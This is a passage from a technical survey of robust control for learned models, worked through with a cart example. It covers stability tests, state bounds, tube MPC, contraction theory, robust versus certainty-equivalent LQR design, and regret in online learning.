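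*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) lists unmodelled dynamics, uncertain parameters and nonlinearities among the things such constraints describe. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) adds saturation and time delay. The analysis replaces the exact relation between v and e with the constraint. Every motion of the true loop satisfies the constraint, but so do some motions that could never occur.

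The test then searches for a quadratic function V of the loop and filter states that decreases whenever all the constraints hold. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, as in the S-procedure, and with the filters fixed, the search is an LMI. The search may fail only because the constraints are too loose.

A neural network controller fits this scheme even though the engineer knows it exactly. The weights are linear and join the learned loop, while the activations go into the uncertain block with the model errors. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) uses this arrangement and combines the constraints on the activations and the errors to derive a condition for a disk margin, a range of simultaneous changes in gain and phase that the loop tolerates. The weak, late motor is one such change.

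Adding a one-neuron network to the cart's controller gives u = -0.25 x1 - x2 + g tanh(x1). The function tanh(x1) is x1/2 plus a remainder of size at most |x1|/2. The x1/2 term weakens the pull toward the centre from 0.25 to 0.25 - g/2, so the gain from a push on the velocity to the position becomes 1/(0.25 - g/2). The remainder has gain g/2, so the product of the gains is below one exactly when g is below 0.25. This limit is sharp because at g = 0.25 the network cancels the whole pull near the centre, and the linearised loop has an eigenvalue of 1. If the track may also bow by 0.02 and the motor may lose 2% of its force, g has to be below 0.23.

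The test works less well for larger networks. ReLU, which passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, satisfies the same constraint as tanh. Two ReLU neurons can reproduce v exactly as ReLU(v) - ReLU(-v), but applying the constraint to each neuron separately allows any value from 0 to 2v. The test must then allow for a 100% error in a quantity that the network computes exactly. Extra constraints that link the neurons narrow this range but make the LMI larger.

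Dean and colleagues describe μ and IQC methods as much less conservative than the traditional small-gain approach. They say that designing controllers with these methods is computationally intractable, although good heuristics exist, and that the results are hard to interpret analytically. Checking a fixed controller with the μ upper bound or an IQC is a convex problem, so their computational objection applies mostly to design.

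### Mismatch with a finite gain

Recent work on learned controllers often specifies the model error only by its gain. Cui and colleagues model the gap between a simulator and the real machine as a block with H-infinity norm at most 1/γ. A feedback gain K is safe if it stabilises the model and the resulting closed loop has H-infinity norm below γ. The loop's output weights both state and input, as H_α does.

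*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear systems that are already stable or that a base controller has stabilised. At each step, the learned controller subtracts its model's prediction from the measured state to estimate the disturbance, then passes that estimate to a learned operator that returns the input. If the model is perfect, the estimate equals the true disturbance. The input then depends only on the disturbance, so there is no feedback through the learned operator, and any stable operator keeps the system stable.

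Model error restores the feedback, because the estimate now contains the mismatch as well as w. The mismatch depends on the state and the input, and both depend on the learned operator. Furieri and colleagues bound each of these links by its gain, and their Theorem 3 guarantees stability if

gain of the learned operator < 1 / (g_Δ (g_F + 1)).

Here g_Δ is the gain of the mismatch and g_F is the gain of the real system from inputs and disturbances to the state. As g_Δ tends to zero, the limit tends to infinity, whereas the classical small-gain condition would require the controller's gain to stay below 1/g_F even with a perfect model.

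Suppose a neural network adds a force to the cart's usual u = Kx. The mismatch has a gain of at most 0.0406. With the error included, the gain from pushes to states is at most 5.70/(1 - 0.23) = 7.42. The true B has size at most 1.02, so g_F is at most 7.57. Under the theorem, the learned operator can have any gain below 2.87, compared with 0.13 under the classical condition. The guarantee depends only on that gain, so it holds even if training stops early or settles on a poor solution.

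The condition contains g_F, a property of the real system, so the engineer has to bound it before using the theorem. Furieri and colleagues also leave open how much model error worsens the performance of the best controller. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) covers controllers that use only measured outputs, and its conditions for robustness to mismatch are likewise sufficient.

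All of these results require an upper bound on the gain of the mismatch, but experiments alone give only lower bounds, since the mismatch may amplify an untried input more. The cart is linear, so eps_A and eps_B limit the mismatch for every input. For a nonlinear machine, the engineer needs a comparable assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant.

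## Turning stability into a bound on the state

The cart has passed its stability tests, so without disturbances it returns to the centre for any error E within the bounds. But a disturbance w acts on it at every step, so it never settles completely. The engineer can't tell from stability alone how far it can stray.

### Input-to-state stability

A loop is input-to-state stable if every motion satisfies

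|x_k| ≤ β(|x_0|, k) + γ(largest |w_j| before step k).

The function β grows with the starting distance and decays to zero as k increases, so the effect of the starting state dies out. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the disturbance's size. The effect of the disturbance may not die out.

Schoellig and colleagues give the Lyapunov form of this property. It requires a function V that lies between two increasing functions of |x| and satisfies

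V(x+) - V(x) ≤ -α(|x|) + σ(|w|),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increasing, and α has no upper limit. Far from the origin α outweighs σ, so V falls. Near the origin V may rise, but only to a level set by the size of the disturbance.

Every stable linear loop with an additive disturbance is input-to-state stable. The effect of the model's error grows with the state, so in the bound below, epsilon appears in the decay factor and only w-bar appears in a separate term.

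### The step bound

The P-norm of the next state is at most the P-norm of (M + E)x plus the P-norm of w. The basic Lyapunov test showed that the first is at most r + epsilon times the P-norm of x, where r is the decay factor of the learned loop. The second is at most sqrt(λ_max) w-bar. Writing p_k for the P-norm at step k gives

p_(k+1) ≤ (r + epsilon) p_k + sqrt(λ_max) w-bar.

If r + epsilon is below 1, repeating this bound produces a geometric series. The contribution of the starting state fades, and in the long run the P-norm is at most

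p* = sqrt(λ_max) w-bar / (1 - r - epsilon).

For the cart, r + epsilon = 0.957 and sqrt(λ_max) w-bar = 0.0249, so p* = 0.575. The largest position among states with P-norm p is p times the square root of the upper left entry of P^(-1), or 0.786p. The cart therefore ends up within 0.452 of the centre. With an exact model, the same calculation gives p* = 0.297 and a position bound of 0.233. A model error of 0.0406 nearly doubles the bound because it reduces 1 - r - epsilon from 0.084 to 0.043.

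The same inequality shows which level sets are robustly invariant. If the P-norm is at most c now, it is at most (r + epsilon)c + sqrt(λ_max) w-bar at the next step, and this is no more than c whenever c ≥ p*. To respect the limit |x1| ≤ 1, the level set also needs 0.786c ≤ 1, so c can be anything from 0.575 to 1.272. The largest choice gives the cart its certificate:

If the errors in A-hat and B-hat are at most 0.02 and the disturbance is at most 0.01 at every step, then every trajectory that starts with x'Px ≤ 1.619 always satisfies that bound, so |x1| ≤ 1 throughout.

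The set includes carts at rest up to 0.717 from the centre. It excludes the earlier cart at position 0.9 with velocity 0.5, for which x'Px is 5.85. It touches the limit at position 1 only where the velocity is -0.607, so a cart there is moving back toward the centre.

The certificate has some margin. With w-bar at 0.01, it holds for epsilon up to 0.064, compared with 0.084 for stability alone. With epsilon at 0.0406, it holds for w-bar up to 0.022. This limit exceeds the w-bar of 0.0174 found earlier for Gaussian noise, so the certificate can cover a run of a million steps with about 95% probability.

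### Tightening the bound

If the model is exact, adding up the largest effects of all past disturbances gives the true worst case. A push w that arrived k steps ago now contributes M^k w to the state, and its largest effect on the position is w-bar times the length of the first row of M^k. For the cart, these lengths are 1, 1.41, 1.25, 0.90 and so on, with a sum of 6.02. Multiplying the sum by w-bar gives a worst position of 0.060, about a quarter of the ellipse's bound of 0.233.

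Two approximations of similar size cause the difference. The step bound treats every new push as if it pointed in the direction where P is largest, which overstates its effect on position by a factor of 1.96. It then applies the decay factor of 0.916 at every step, which roughly doubles the sum again.

A better ellipse removes most of the slack. Describe an ellipse by the matrix X = P^(-1), so that its extent in a unit direction c is sqrt(c'Xc), and let d bound the total push at each step. After one step, the extent is at most sqrt(c'MXM'c) + d. For any number s between 0 and 1, the square of this sum is at most c'MXM'c/s + d²/(1 - s). The ellipse is therefore invariant if

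X = MXM'/s + d² I/(1 - s).

This is a Lyapunov equation for the transpose of M/sqrt(s), and it has a solution when s exceeds the square of the spectral radius. The engineer solves it for several values of s and keeps the ellipse with the smallest extent in position. The best value for the cart is about s = 0.71, which gives a position bound of 0.064.

The same ellipse can also allow for model error. Its longest half-axis is 6.66d, so while the state is inside the ellipse, the total push is at most w-bar + epsilon × 6.66d. Setting this equal to d gives d = 0.0137 and a position bound of 0.088.

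| Method | Exact model | epsilon = 0.0406 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse from Q = I | 0.233 | 0.452 |
| Optimised ellipse | 0.064 | 0.088 |
| Summed responses | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The last entry comes from applying the same argument to the sum of the sizes of all the powers of M, which is 6.25. In the long run, |x| is therefore at most 6.25 times the largest total push, which is at most w-bar + epsilon|x|. No method could reduce this entry below 0.074, because the worst allowed E and a constant push hold the cart at that value.

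Polytopes, sets with flat faces, can approximate the exact set as closely as the engineer likes. Let W be the set of possible disturbances, here a disc of radius 0.01. Since |M^10| is 0.024, the image of W under M^10 fits inside 0.024W. Adding W and its images under M, M^2, ..., M^9, then scaling the result by 1/(1 - 0.024), gives an invariant set that reaches only 0.061 in position. Replacing the disc with an octagon that contains it makes this set a polygon and slightly increases the bound. The polygon can have up to 80 sides, and in higher dimensions the number of faces can grow much faster.

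*Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data* (2026) measures a matrix's gain this way, as the smallest ρ for which the matrix maps W into ρW. The shape of W matters. For the cart, the gain of M is 1.43 when W is a disc, so one step gives no useful bound, but P-norm ellipses shrink at every step.

In *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, Ho and Doyle (2020) build their norm from the disturbances. Its unit ball is the smallest symmetric convex set that contains every disturbance, including some fictitious ones that account for the controller's initial guesses. Each disturbance then has size at most 1, so the step bound becomes μ|x| + 1, with a long-run level of 1/(1 - μ). Their controller learns as it runs and may violate this bound, but they prove it does so only finitely often. From this they derive worst-case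 and long-run bounds without prior limits on the dynamics or the noise. The result requires an input that acts directly on every state variable. The cart doesn't have one, because its force cannot change the position within one step.

### The gap between predicted and true motion

An engineer often wants to know how far the real machine can depart from a particular prediction. Let z be the state predicted by the learned loop, z+ = Mz, and let e = x - z. Subtracting the prediction from the true motion gives

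e+ = Me + Ex + w.

The gap passes through the same stable matrix M as the state, so old errors fade while new ones arrive.

The cart on the bowed track with the weak motor starts at rest at 0.7 with no other disturbance. After four steps, the learned model predicts a position of 0.219, while the real cart is at 0.257. This gap of 0.038 is the largest, and it disappears as both carts approach the centre.

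The result is very different if the engineer records the planned forces and replays them without feedback. The gap then obeys

e+ = A-hat e + D_A x + D_B u + w,

and A-hat does not shrink it. The same cart gets no closer to the centre than 0.27. The bow then pushes it outward, and it passes the limit at step 16, although the plan would have brought it to rest at the centre.

When the model is unstable, an open-loop prediction can become useless within a short planning horizon. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system whose larger eigenvalue is 1.44, with disturbances of up to 0.1 in each state variable and a limit of 3 on the state. Without feedback, a single disturbance of 0.1 in the second variable grows to 4.0 in ten steps. With the paper's feedback gain, the closed-loop eigenvalues have magnitude 0.52, so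 the effect of each disturbance roughly halves at every step.

### Tubes and constraint tightening

A predictive controller can use this fact to follow a planned path safely. It plans states z and inputs v on the learned model, then applies

u = v + K(x - z).

The gap follows e+ = Me + d, where d = D_A x + D_B u + w combines the model error and the disturbance. If d always lies in a known set, the engineer can compute a robustly invariant set for e. The real state then stays within that set around each planned state, and these sets together form a tube. The plan must keep the whole tube within the limits, so the engineer tightens the limits on z by the width of the tube and those on v by the largest possible correction Ke.

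The tube need not have its full width from the start. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies a growing margin to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The plan starts at the measured state, so the initial gap is zero, and the later margins follow

δ_(i+1) = 0.815 δ_i + δ_1.

Over the 20-step horizon, the margin rises to 5.3 times δ_1, close to its limit of 5.4. For the cart with an exact model, the position margins are 0.010, 0.024 and 0.037 for the first three steps and approach 0.060. A plan may therefore come within 0.010 of the position limit on the next step, but must leave more room on later steps.

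The main difficulty with a learned model is finding the set that contains d. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) points out that tube designs need this set but earlier work on tubes does not supply it for a learned model. Its solution uses feedback linearization, which cancels known nonlinear terms, and a formula that converts the identification error into an added disturbance. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that the mismatch depends on the planned path, so a plan with larger states and inputs can create larger errors.

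A tube computed from data is usually wider than one computed from the true matrices. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2026) attributes this to an outer approximation of the disturbance's effect after one step and to the need to cover every model consistent with the data. If the margins leave no room within the limits, no plan is possible. The engineer can use linear programming to check for this before operation.

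### The circular assumption

The tube argument is circular because it assumes a fixed set containing d, and such a set exists only while x and u stay bounded, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

For the cart, assume that |x| stays below 1.1 and |u| below 0.5. The combined push is then at most 0.02 × 1.1 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.042. Summing the responses bounds the gap by 0.253 in position and 0.263 in length, and the correction Ke by 0.070. The plan must therefore satisfy |z1| ≤ 0.747, |z| ≤ 0.837 and |v| ≤ 0.430.

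These limits let us prove the assumption by induction. The gap starts at zero, so the first state and input satisfy the assumed bounds. If the bounds have held up to some step, every push so far has been at most 0.042, so the next gap is within the tube. The tightened limits then keep the next state and input within the assumed bounds. The assumption therefore holds for as long as the controller has a valid plan.

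The position margin of 0.253 is much larger than the 0.081 found earlier because the tube uses the same push of 0.042 everywhere, even near the centre. Lei and colleagues avoid this by making the margin depend on the state, while keeping the planning problem convex. Their tube consists of shifted and scaled copies of one polytope. At each corner, the allowance for model error is the error bound times the sum of the lengths of the state and the input.

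Their argument has a further circularity because the model is still learning during operation. The error bound assumes that the state and input stay within their limits, but the proof that they do uses the error bound. Recursive feasibility resolves this by ensuring that if a safe plan exists now, another will exist at the next step. To obtain it, they require each plan to end in a robustly invariant set and never let the set of possible models grow. If a plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 - delta, a plan exists at every later step and the limits always hold.

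The error bound contains the size of the true matrices, so an engineer using this result still needs some prior limit on them. The paper also describes a Euclidean ball as robustly invariant, which cannot be right for the cart. From a state on the ball's boundary with equal position and velocity, the next position is 1.41 times the radius, whatever the force, so the state leaves the ball. A level set of the controller's cost function would be more suitable.

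The tube can become narrower as more data arrive. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) updates the model, the feedback gain and the tube's cross-section together. Unlike Lei and colleagues' method, it does not assume that one gain and one quadratic Lyapunov function work for the whole initial set of models.

### Bounds between pairs of trajectories

For a linear loop, the difference between two undisturbed motions obeys the same equation as a single motion, so stability also bounds that difference. A nonlinear loop may return to its equilibrium even though neighbouring motions separate along the way. Incremental stability requires every pair of motions to converge, so any separation is temporary.

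Contraction theory proves this property by comparing neighbouring states. Let x+ = f(x) be the closed loop and J(x) its matrix of partial derivatives. The loop contracts with factor α below 1 if a positive definite matrix P(x), which may vary with the state, satisfies

J(x)' P(f(x)) J(x) ≤ α² P(x)

at every state. For f(x) = Mx and constant P, this is the Lyapunov condition with α as the decay factor.

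Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, derive the resulting bound. If the eigenvalues of P(x) always lie between m_1 and m_2, and one of the two motions receives pushes of size at most d, the gap between them is at most

α^k L_0 / sqrt(m_1) + d sqrt(m_2/m_1) (1 - α^k)/(1 - α).

L_0 is the initial length, measured with P(x), of a path joining the two states. The first term decays to zero, so in the limit the distance between the states is at most d sqrt(m_2/m_1)/(1 - α).

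We can apply this to a learned model by treating the predicted motion as the undisturbed one and the model's error as the disturbance to the true motion. Only the learned loop has to be contracting. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the corresponding result in continuous time, where the contraction rate replaces 1 - α.

Suppose the learned loop is x+ = 0.5x + 0.3 sin x. Its derivative is always between 0.2 and 0.8, so α = 0.8 with P = 1. If the model is wrong by at most 0.01, the true state eventually stays within 0.05 of the prediction. The 0.01 bound may hold only in a limited region, say |x| ≤ 2, which creates the same circularity as before. If the prediction and the true state both start at 1.5, the prediction never exceeds 1.5 and the true state never exceeds 1.55, so the true state cannot leave the region.

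Contraction also avoids the unlimited growth that often occurs in bounds based on Lipschitz constants. If a loop can stretch the gap by a factor L at each step, the simplest bound after k steps is d(1 + L + ... + L^(k-1)), which grows without limit when L is at least 1. The cart's learned loop has L = 1.43, so with pushes of 0.01 this bound reaches 0.79 after ten steps, although the true gap can never exceed 0.063. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) describes a tube method for nonlinear systems that avoids this growth with feedback that brings nearby trajectories together.

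### Worst-case and mean-square bounds

All of these bounds hold even if the disturbance pushes in the worst direction at every step. If the disturbance is random noise with mean zero, independent from step to step, its effects partly cancel. We can then add variances instead of magnitudes, which gives a bound on the average squared state.

Schoellig and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition for this case. If V falls on average by at least ℓ(x) - c at each step, the long-run average of ℓ(x) is at most c. For the cart with an exact model and noise of standard deviation 0.003 in each coordinate, the expected change in V is

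-|x|² + 0.003² × trace(P).

The long-run average of |x|² is therefore 0.000066. The root-mean-square position is 0.0073, about an eighth of the worst case of 0.060. With epsilon at 0.0406, the P from Q = I gives a root-mean-square bound of 0.022, compared with the worst-case bound of 0.452. The model error does not average out, so it still enters through the factor r + epsilon.

A mean-square bound still allows the state to exceed a given limit, but Tsukamoto and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert it into a bound on the probability of that happening. The probability that a deviation reaches a given size is at most the deviation's mean square divided by the square of that size. For the cart with an exact model, the long-run probability of being beyond position 1 is at most 0.000053 at any one step. Adding this bound over 1,000 steps gives at most a 5.3% chance of at least one violation.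 After about 19,000 steps, the sum exceeds 1 and is no longer a useful bound. A far smaller estimate would be possible with Gaussian noise, but Markov's inequality uses only the mean square.

Even a mean-square bound may be impossible if the inputs are limited. Consider x+ = 1.1x + u + w with |u| at most 1. Once x exceeds 10, even the strongest input cannot bring it back unless the noise also pushes it down, and unbounded noise will eventually push x that far. In their paper on input limits, Lei and colleagues therefore assume that |A| is at most 1 and that the inputs can reach every state. They obtain high-probability bounds on the state even with unbounded noise. The condition on |A| is stricter than it needs to be, although they call it necessary. The matrix M has size 1.43, yet a system with A = M keeps its mean square bounded with no input.

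## Repairing a failed check by redesigning the controller

Suppose the cart's engineer had started with a gentler gain, K = [-0.04, -0.4], to spare the motor. Both eigenvalues of the learned loop are then 0.8, and epsilon is only 0.028 because |K| is small. The loop still fails the basic Lyapunov test because, with Q = I, the largest eigenvalue of P is about 42, which limits the allowable epsilon to 0.012. The engineer could gather more data, look for a better P, change the gain or restrict the machine's operating range.

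### Finding out what binds

A better P can raise the limit on epsilon only as far as the reciprocal of the learned loop's H-infinity norm. For the gentle gain, that reciprocal is 0.037. Since epsilon is 0.028, a better P exists and the loop is stable. If epsilon had been above 0.037, the engineer would have needed more data, knowledge of the error's structure or another gain.

The next problem is the state bound. Summing the loop's responses, as before, gives a long-run position bound of 1.30, which exceeds the limit of 1. Repeating the calculation with epsilon set to zero gives 0.28, so the excess comes from the model's error, and about a fifth more data would bring the bound down to 1. If the bound had exceeded 1 even with an exact model, more data could not have brought it within the limit.

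This failure can also be fixed without new data or a new gain. Bounding the two pushes D_A x and D_B u separately, instead of combining them in epsilon, reduces the position bound from 1.30 to 0.67.

Restricting the operating range can't repair a failed stability test on the cart, because a linear loop behaves the same way at every scale. Restricting the range can help with a nonlinear machine, because its model is often more accurate in a smaller region.

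### Three gains for the cart

Changing the gain affects every part of the check at once. The table compares the gentle gain, the usual one and the aggressive one that stops the learned cart in two steps.

| K | Tolerated size of E | Tolerated equal error in A and B, using epsilon | The same, with A and B kept separate | Long-run position bound, exact model | Largest force from rest at position 1 |
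|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.04, -0.4] | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| [-0.25, -1] | 0.175 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
| [-1, -2] | 0.414 | 0.128 | 0.167 | 0.024 | 1 |

A faster loop tolerates a larger E because it amplifies pushes less, but a larger gain turns an error in B into a larger E. The aggressive gain tolerates an E 2.4 times as large as the usual gain does, but an error in A and B only 1.5 times as large, or 1.08 times when the two errors are kept separate. The worst error for the aggressive gain makes the state change sign at every step. The controller then commands a force about 1.5 times the length of the state, so an error in B has a large effect.

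The comparison also assumes that the motor can deliver any force instantly. If the motor could change the velocity by at most 0.1 per step, only the gentle controller could bring the cart back from rest at position 1 without hitting that limit. A delay of one step between measuring the state and applying the force would destabilise both faster loops but not the gentle one.

An engineer can choose among gains by assigning a cost to the motion. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared states and squared inputs. For the learned cart with independent noise of equal size in both coordinates, K = [-0.25, -1] is exactly the LQR gain for the cost

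0.25 x1² + x2² + u².

Its average cost is 4 times the noise variance, compared with 12.5 for the gentle gain and 10.75 for the aggressive one. It is a certainty-equivalent controller, designed as if the learned model were exact, whereas a robust controller is designed to work for every system within the error bounds.

### Designing for the whole error set

Ideally, a robust design would minimise the worst cost over all permitted systems. Dean and colleagues note that this problem is computationally intractable in general, so they minimise an upper bound on the cost instead.

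They use system level synthesis, a method that designs the loop's responses and recovers the controller afterwards. Let Φ_x(k) be the effect of a push on the state k steps later, and Φ_u(k) its effect on the input. For a fixed gain, these are M^(k-1) and KM^(k-1), which are awkward to optimise because K appears in high powers. But if the responses themselves are the unknowns, the learned model requires only that

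Φ_x(1) = I and Φ_x(k+1) = A-hat Φ_x(k) + B-hat Φ_u(k).

These equations are linear in the unknowns. Any stable responses that satisfy them correspond to a controller, possibly with memory, that stabilises the learned model.

Let J be the square root of the average cost. If H_α, the earlier bound that keeps the errors in A and B apart, is below one, then

J on the true system ≤ J on the learned model / (1 - H_α).

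Dean and colleagues minimise the right side in two stages:

minimise over γ in [0, 1): 1/(1 - γ) × the smallest J on the learned model among responses with H_α ≤ γ.

For a fixed γ, the inner problem is convex, and the outer problem is a search over that single number. Any controller that satisfies the constraints stabilises the true system, even if the solver stopped before reaching the optimum.

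Their Theorem 4.1 bounds what this protection costs. Write K* for the gain that is optimal on the true system and J* for its cost, and let

ζ = (eps_A + eps_B |K*|) × the H-infinity norm of the resolvent of A + BK*.

If ζ is at most 1/5 and α = 1/2, the robust controller's J is at most (1 + 5ζ)J*. The proof uses K* as a candidate solution. When ζ is small, K* satisfies the constraints on the learned model, so the solver's controller has a bound at least as good as that of K*. Moving K* from the true system to the learned model and moving the solver's controller back each contribute a factor close to one. The product of these factors is at most 1/(1 - (1 + √2)ζ), which is no more than 1 + 5ζ when ζ is at most 1/5.

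J is the square root of the average cost, so the average cost rises by a fraction of about 10ζ when ζ is small. This is probably why Mania and colleagues quote the bound with 10 instead of 5.

For the learned cart, ζ is 0.23, just above the theorem's limit of 1/5. For the theorem to apply, the errors in A and B would have to be below 0.017 instead of 0.02. Even then the guarantee would be weak, because at ζ = 1/5 it allows J to double and the average cost to quadruple.

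A solver cannot handle infinitely many responses, so Dean and colleagues give two approximations. The first keeps the first L responses and adds the size of the discarded tail to H_α. The required L grows only logarithmically as the model's error shrinks, and the bound on the extra cost becomes 10ζ. The second restricts the controller to a constant gain K and uses a single Lyapunov matrix X for both the cost and the robustness condition. Replacing the product KX with a new unknown Z makes the constraints linear for a fixed γ, and the gain is K = ZX^(-1).

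### How often the certainty-equivalent design failed

Dean and colleagues tested these designs on the three heat sources from their bootstrap experiments. The cost weights squared inputs 1,000 times as heavily as squared states, and the noise and exploratory inputs both have variance 1. They designed controllers from each of the 100 data sets, using responses of length 32 for the first approximation.

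With 60 rollouts, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 experiments.

As with the source that appeared to cool itself, a small underestimate can leave the cooling too weak. Without cooling, one mode of the true system grows by 2.4% per step, and the optimal controller only reduces its per-step factor from 1.024 to 0.961. If B is known exactly but the estimate of this factor is about 0.03 too low, the mode still grows under the certainty-equivalent gain.

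The certainty-equivalent design failed without warning. If the error bounds are too large, the robust design problem has no solution, which warns the user. An engineer can get a similar warning by computing H_α for the certainty-equivalent controller after designing it.

When the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust ones. The constant robust gain did slightly worse than the controller with memory. Using the bootstrap's error bounds instead of the true errors increased the cost modestly.

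Dean and colleagues report that their best robust results came from fixing γ at 0.999 and minimising only the cost on the learned model, which performed nearly an order of magnitude better than searching for the best γ. This choice leaves the stability requirement almost unchanged, but it guarantees only that J is at most 1,000 times its value on the learned model. They had no theorem for how this version's cost depends on the amount of data.

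### Why a small error costs its square

Mania and colleagues explain the certainty-equivalent controller's good performance. They prove that its extra average cost is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the errors in both A and B, provided that ε is small enough. The reason is that the cost has a minimum at K*, so its slope there is zero. For any stabilising gain K, the extra cost is exactly

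trace(Σ (K - K*)'(W_u + B'P*B)(K - K*)).

Here Σ is the long-run covariance of the state under K, W_u is the weight on the inputs, and x'P*x is the optimal future cost from state x without noise. The gain error K - K* appears twice and is roughly proportional to the model error.

On the cart with the bowed track and the weak motor, the optimal gain is [-0.273, -1.018]. Using [-0.25, -1] instead raises the average cost by 0.27%. If the bow and the motor's loss of force were half as large, the increase would be about 0.07%.

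The proof needs ε to be small for two reasons. First, the gain comes from the Riccati equation, the matrix equation that gives P*, and its solution can be very sensitive to errors in the model. For example, if A is 1 and the true B is a small positive number, but the estimate of B is zero, then no controller can stabilise the estimated system, however small the estimation error. The permitted error therefore has to depend on the system. Second, the gain error must be small enough that the true loop remains stable.

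The explicit conditions are very cautious. For the learned cart, the theorem requires ε below 0.00003, about 1/600 of what the robust theorem allows. One step of the proof bounds the gain error by at least 602 times the model error, but on the bowed cart the gain error is only 1.5 times the model error. The condition is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular controller is safe. The cart's own controller passes the direct stability tests with errors of 0.02.

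The two papers' results are compatible because both are upper bounds and they cover different ranges of error. Mania and colleagues' bound falls faster as the model improves, while Dean and colleagues' bound holds for larger errors and depends less strongly on quantities such as the transient constant tau. When the estimation error falls like 1/√N with N rollouts, the extra cost is bounded by a multiple of 1/√N for the robust controller and of 1/N for the certainty-equivalent controller. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data for the robust controller and twice as much for the certainty-equivalent one.

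The linear rate may also understate how well the robust controller performs. When the error is small, the controller's penalty on H_α probably shifts the gain in proportion to the error, which would raise the cost only quadratically in the error.

### Choosing a design

It makes sense to design the certainty-equivalent controller first, then apply the stability test and compute the state bound. If the controller passes with some margin, a robust design would add little. If it fails and more data is hard to collect, a robust design is preferable because it may find a controller that meets the stability condition.

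A solver can combine these steps by minimising the cost on the learned model subject to the stability condition. If the certainty-equivalent controller satisfies the condition, the solver returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the solver gives up some performance to make the loop stable. Mania and colleagues use this to explain why fixing γ at 0.999 worked well when the errors were small.

For the cart, H_α is 0.129 at the best α, so the solver would return K = [-0.25, -1]. The cost bound guarantees that the average cost on the true system is at most 32% above its value on the learned model. On the bowed cart, the average cost is 1.8% above that value.

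An engineer who needs a state bound should set γ well below 0.999, because a loop that is only just stable for the worst error can still amplify a disturbance enormously. Neither paper's cost guarantee limits the cart's position, so the engineer has to check a redesigned controller with the state bound again.

### Controllers that see only some of the state

Every controller so far measures the whole state. If the cart had only a position sensor, its controller would have to estimate the velocity. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the measurements and applies the LQR gain to that estimate.

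John Doyle showed in 1978 that these optimal controllers have no guaranteed gain margin, the range by which the strength of the actuator can change before the loop becomes unstable. A two-state system in continuous time shows how small the margin can be:

dx1/dt = x1 + x2

dx2/dt = x2 + mu

The controller measures x1 with noise of unit intensity and assumes that the actuator gain m is 1. The cost is q(x1 + x2)² + u², and a single random disturbance of intensity q acts equally on both states. Both entries of the optimal control gain are then -f, and both entries of the filter's correction gain are f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The true loop is unstable whenever m exceeds 1 + 1/f², so the margin above m = 1 shrinks toward zero as q grows. With q = 60, f is 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable.

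Mania and colleagues also prove a quadratic cost bound for this kind of controller and compare it with Doyle's result. The same gain margin would have to hold for every system, whereas the error their theorem tolerates depends on the system. Optimality alone is therefore not evidence of robustness, and the engineer has to test the combined loop of machine, filter and gain.

### Learning while the controller runs

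If the engineer cannot stop the machine to collect more data, the controller can learn during operation. Researchers usually measure its performance by regret, the total extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that was optimal from the start.

The two cost bounds lead to different regret rates. Suppose the controller adds random probing of variance s² to its input. The probing adds about Ts² to the total cost, and the model's error after T steps is about 1/(s√T). If the extra cost per step from model error is proportional to the error, the total is about √T/s + Ts², and the best s gives regret of order T^(2/3). If it is proportional to the square of the error, the total is about 1/s² + Ts², which gives regret of order √T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. When the whole system is unknown, no algorithm can improve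 on √T in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

Random probing also explores directions where data are already plentiful. Bartos and colleagues replace it with an exploration bonus, which lowers the cost of moving in directions where data are scarce. The design usually remains an ordinary LQR problem, and the regret is still of order √T. They assume that the first certainty-equivalent controller already stabilises the true system, which a robust stability test can establish if the initial error bounds are tight enough.

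Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, start with a known stabilising gain K_0. Their algorithm runs K_0 with probing for a warm-up period proportional to log T, then applies certainty-equivalent gains without probing and updates them as data arrive. It returns to K_0 permanently if the estimated model has no suitable Riccati solution, the new gain is too large or the state grows too large. Without this fallback, a single bad estimate could make the expected regret enormous. They make the warm-up long enough that the chance of failure is about 1/T², because a failure can add regret of order T.

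Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order log² T when every model error that cannot be detected in data from the optimal controller is harmless. For example, take a single state with x+ = ax + bu + w. Under a fixed gain k, the data determine only a + bk. If the objective does not penalize inputs, the optimal gain is -a/b, and the errors that are undetectable under this gain change a and b in the same proportion. These errors leave a/b unchanged, so the gain remains optimal. If the objective does penalize inputs, the optimal gain depends on more than a/b, and undetectable errors can change it. Vignola and colleagues also prove that regret of order √T is unavoidable for some families of systems in which the condition fails.

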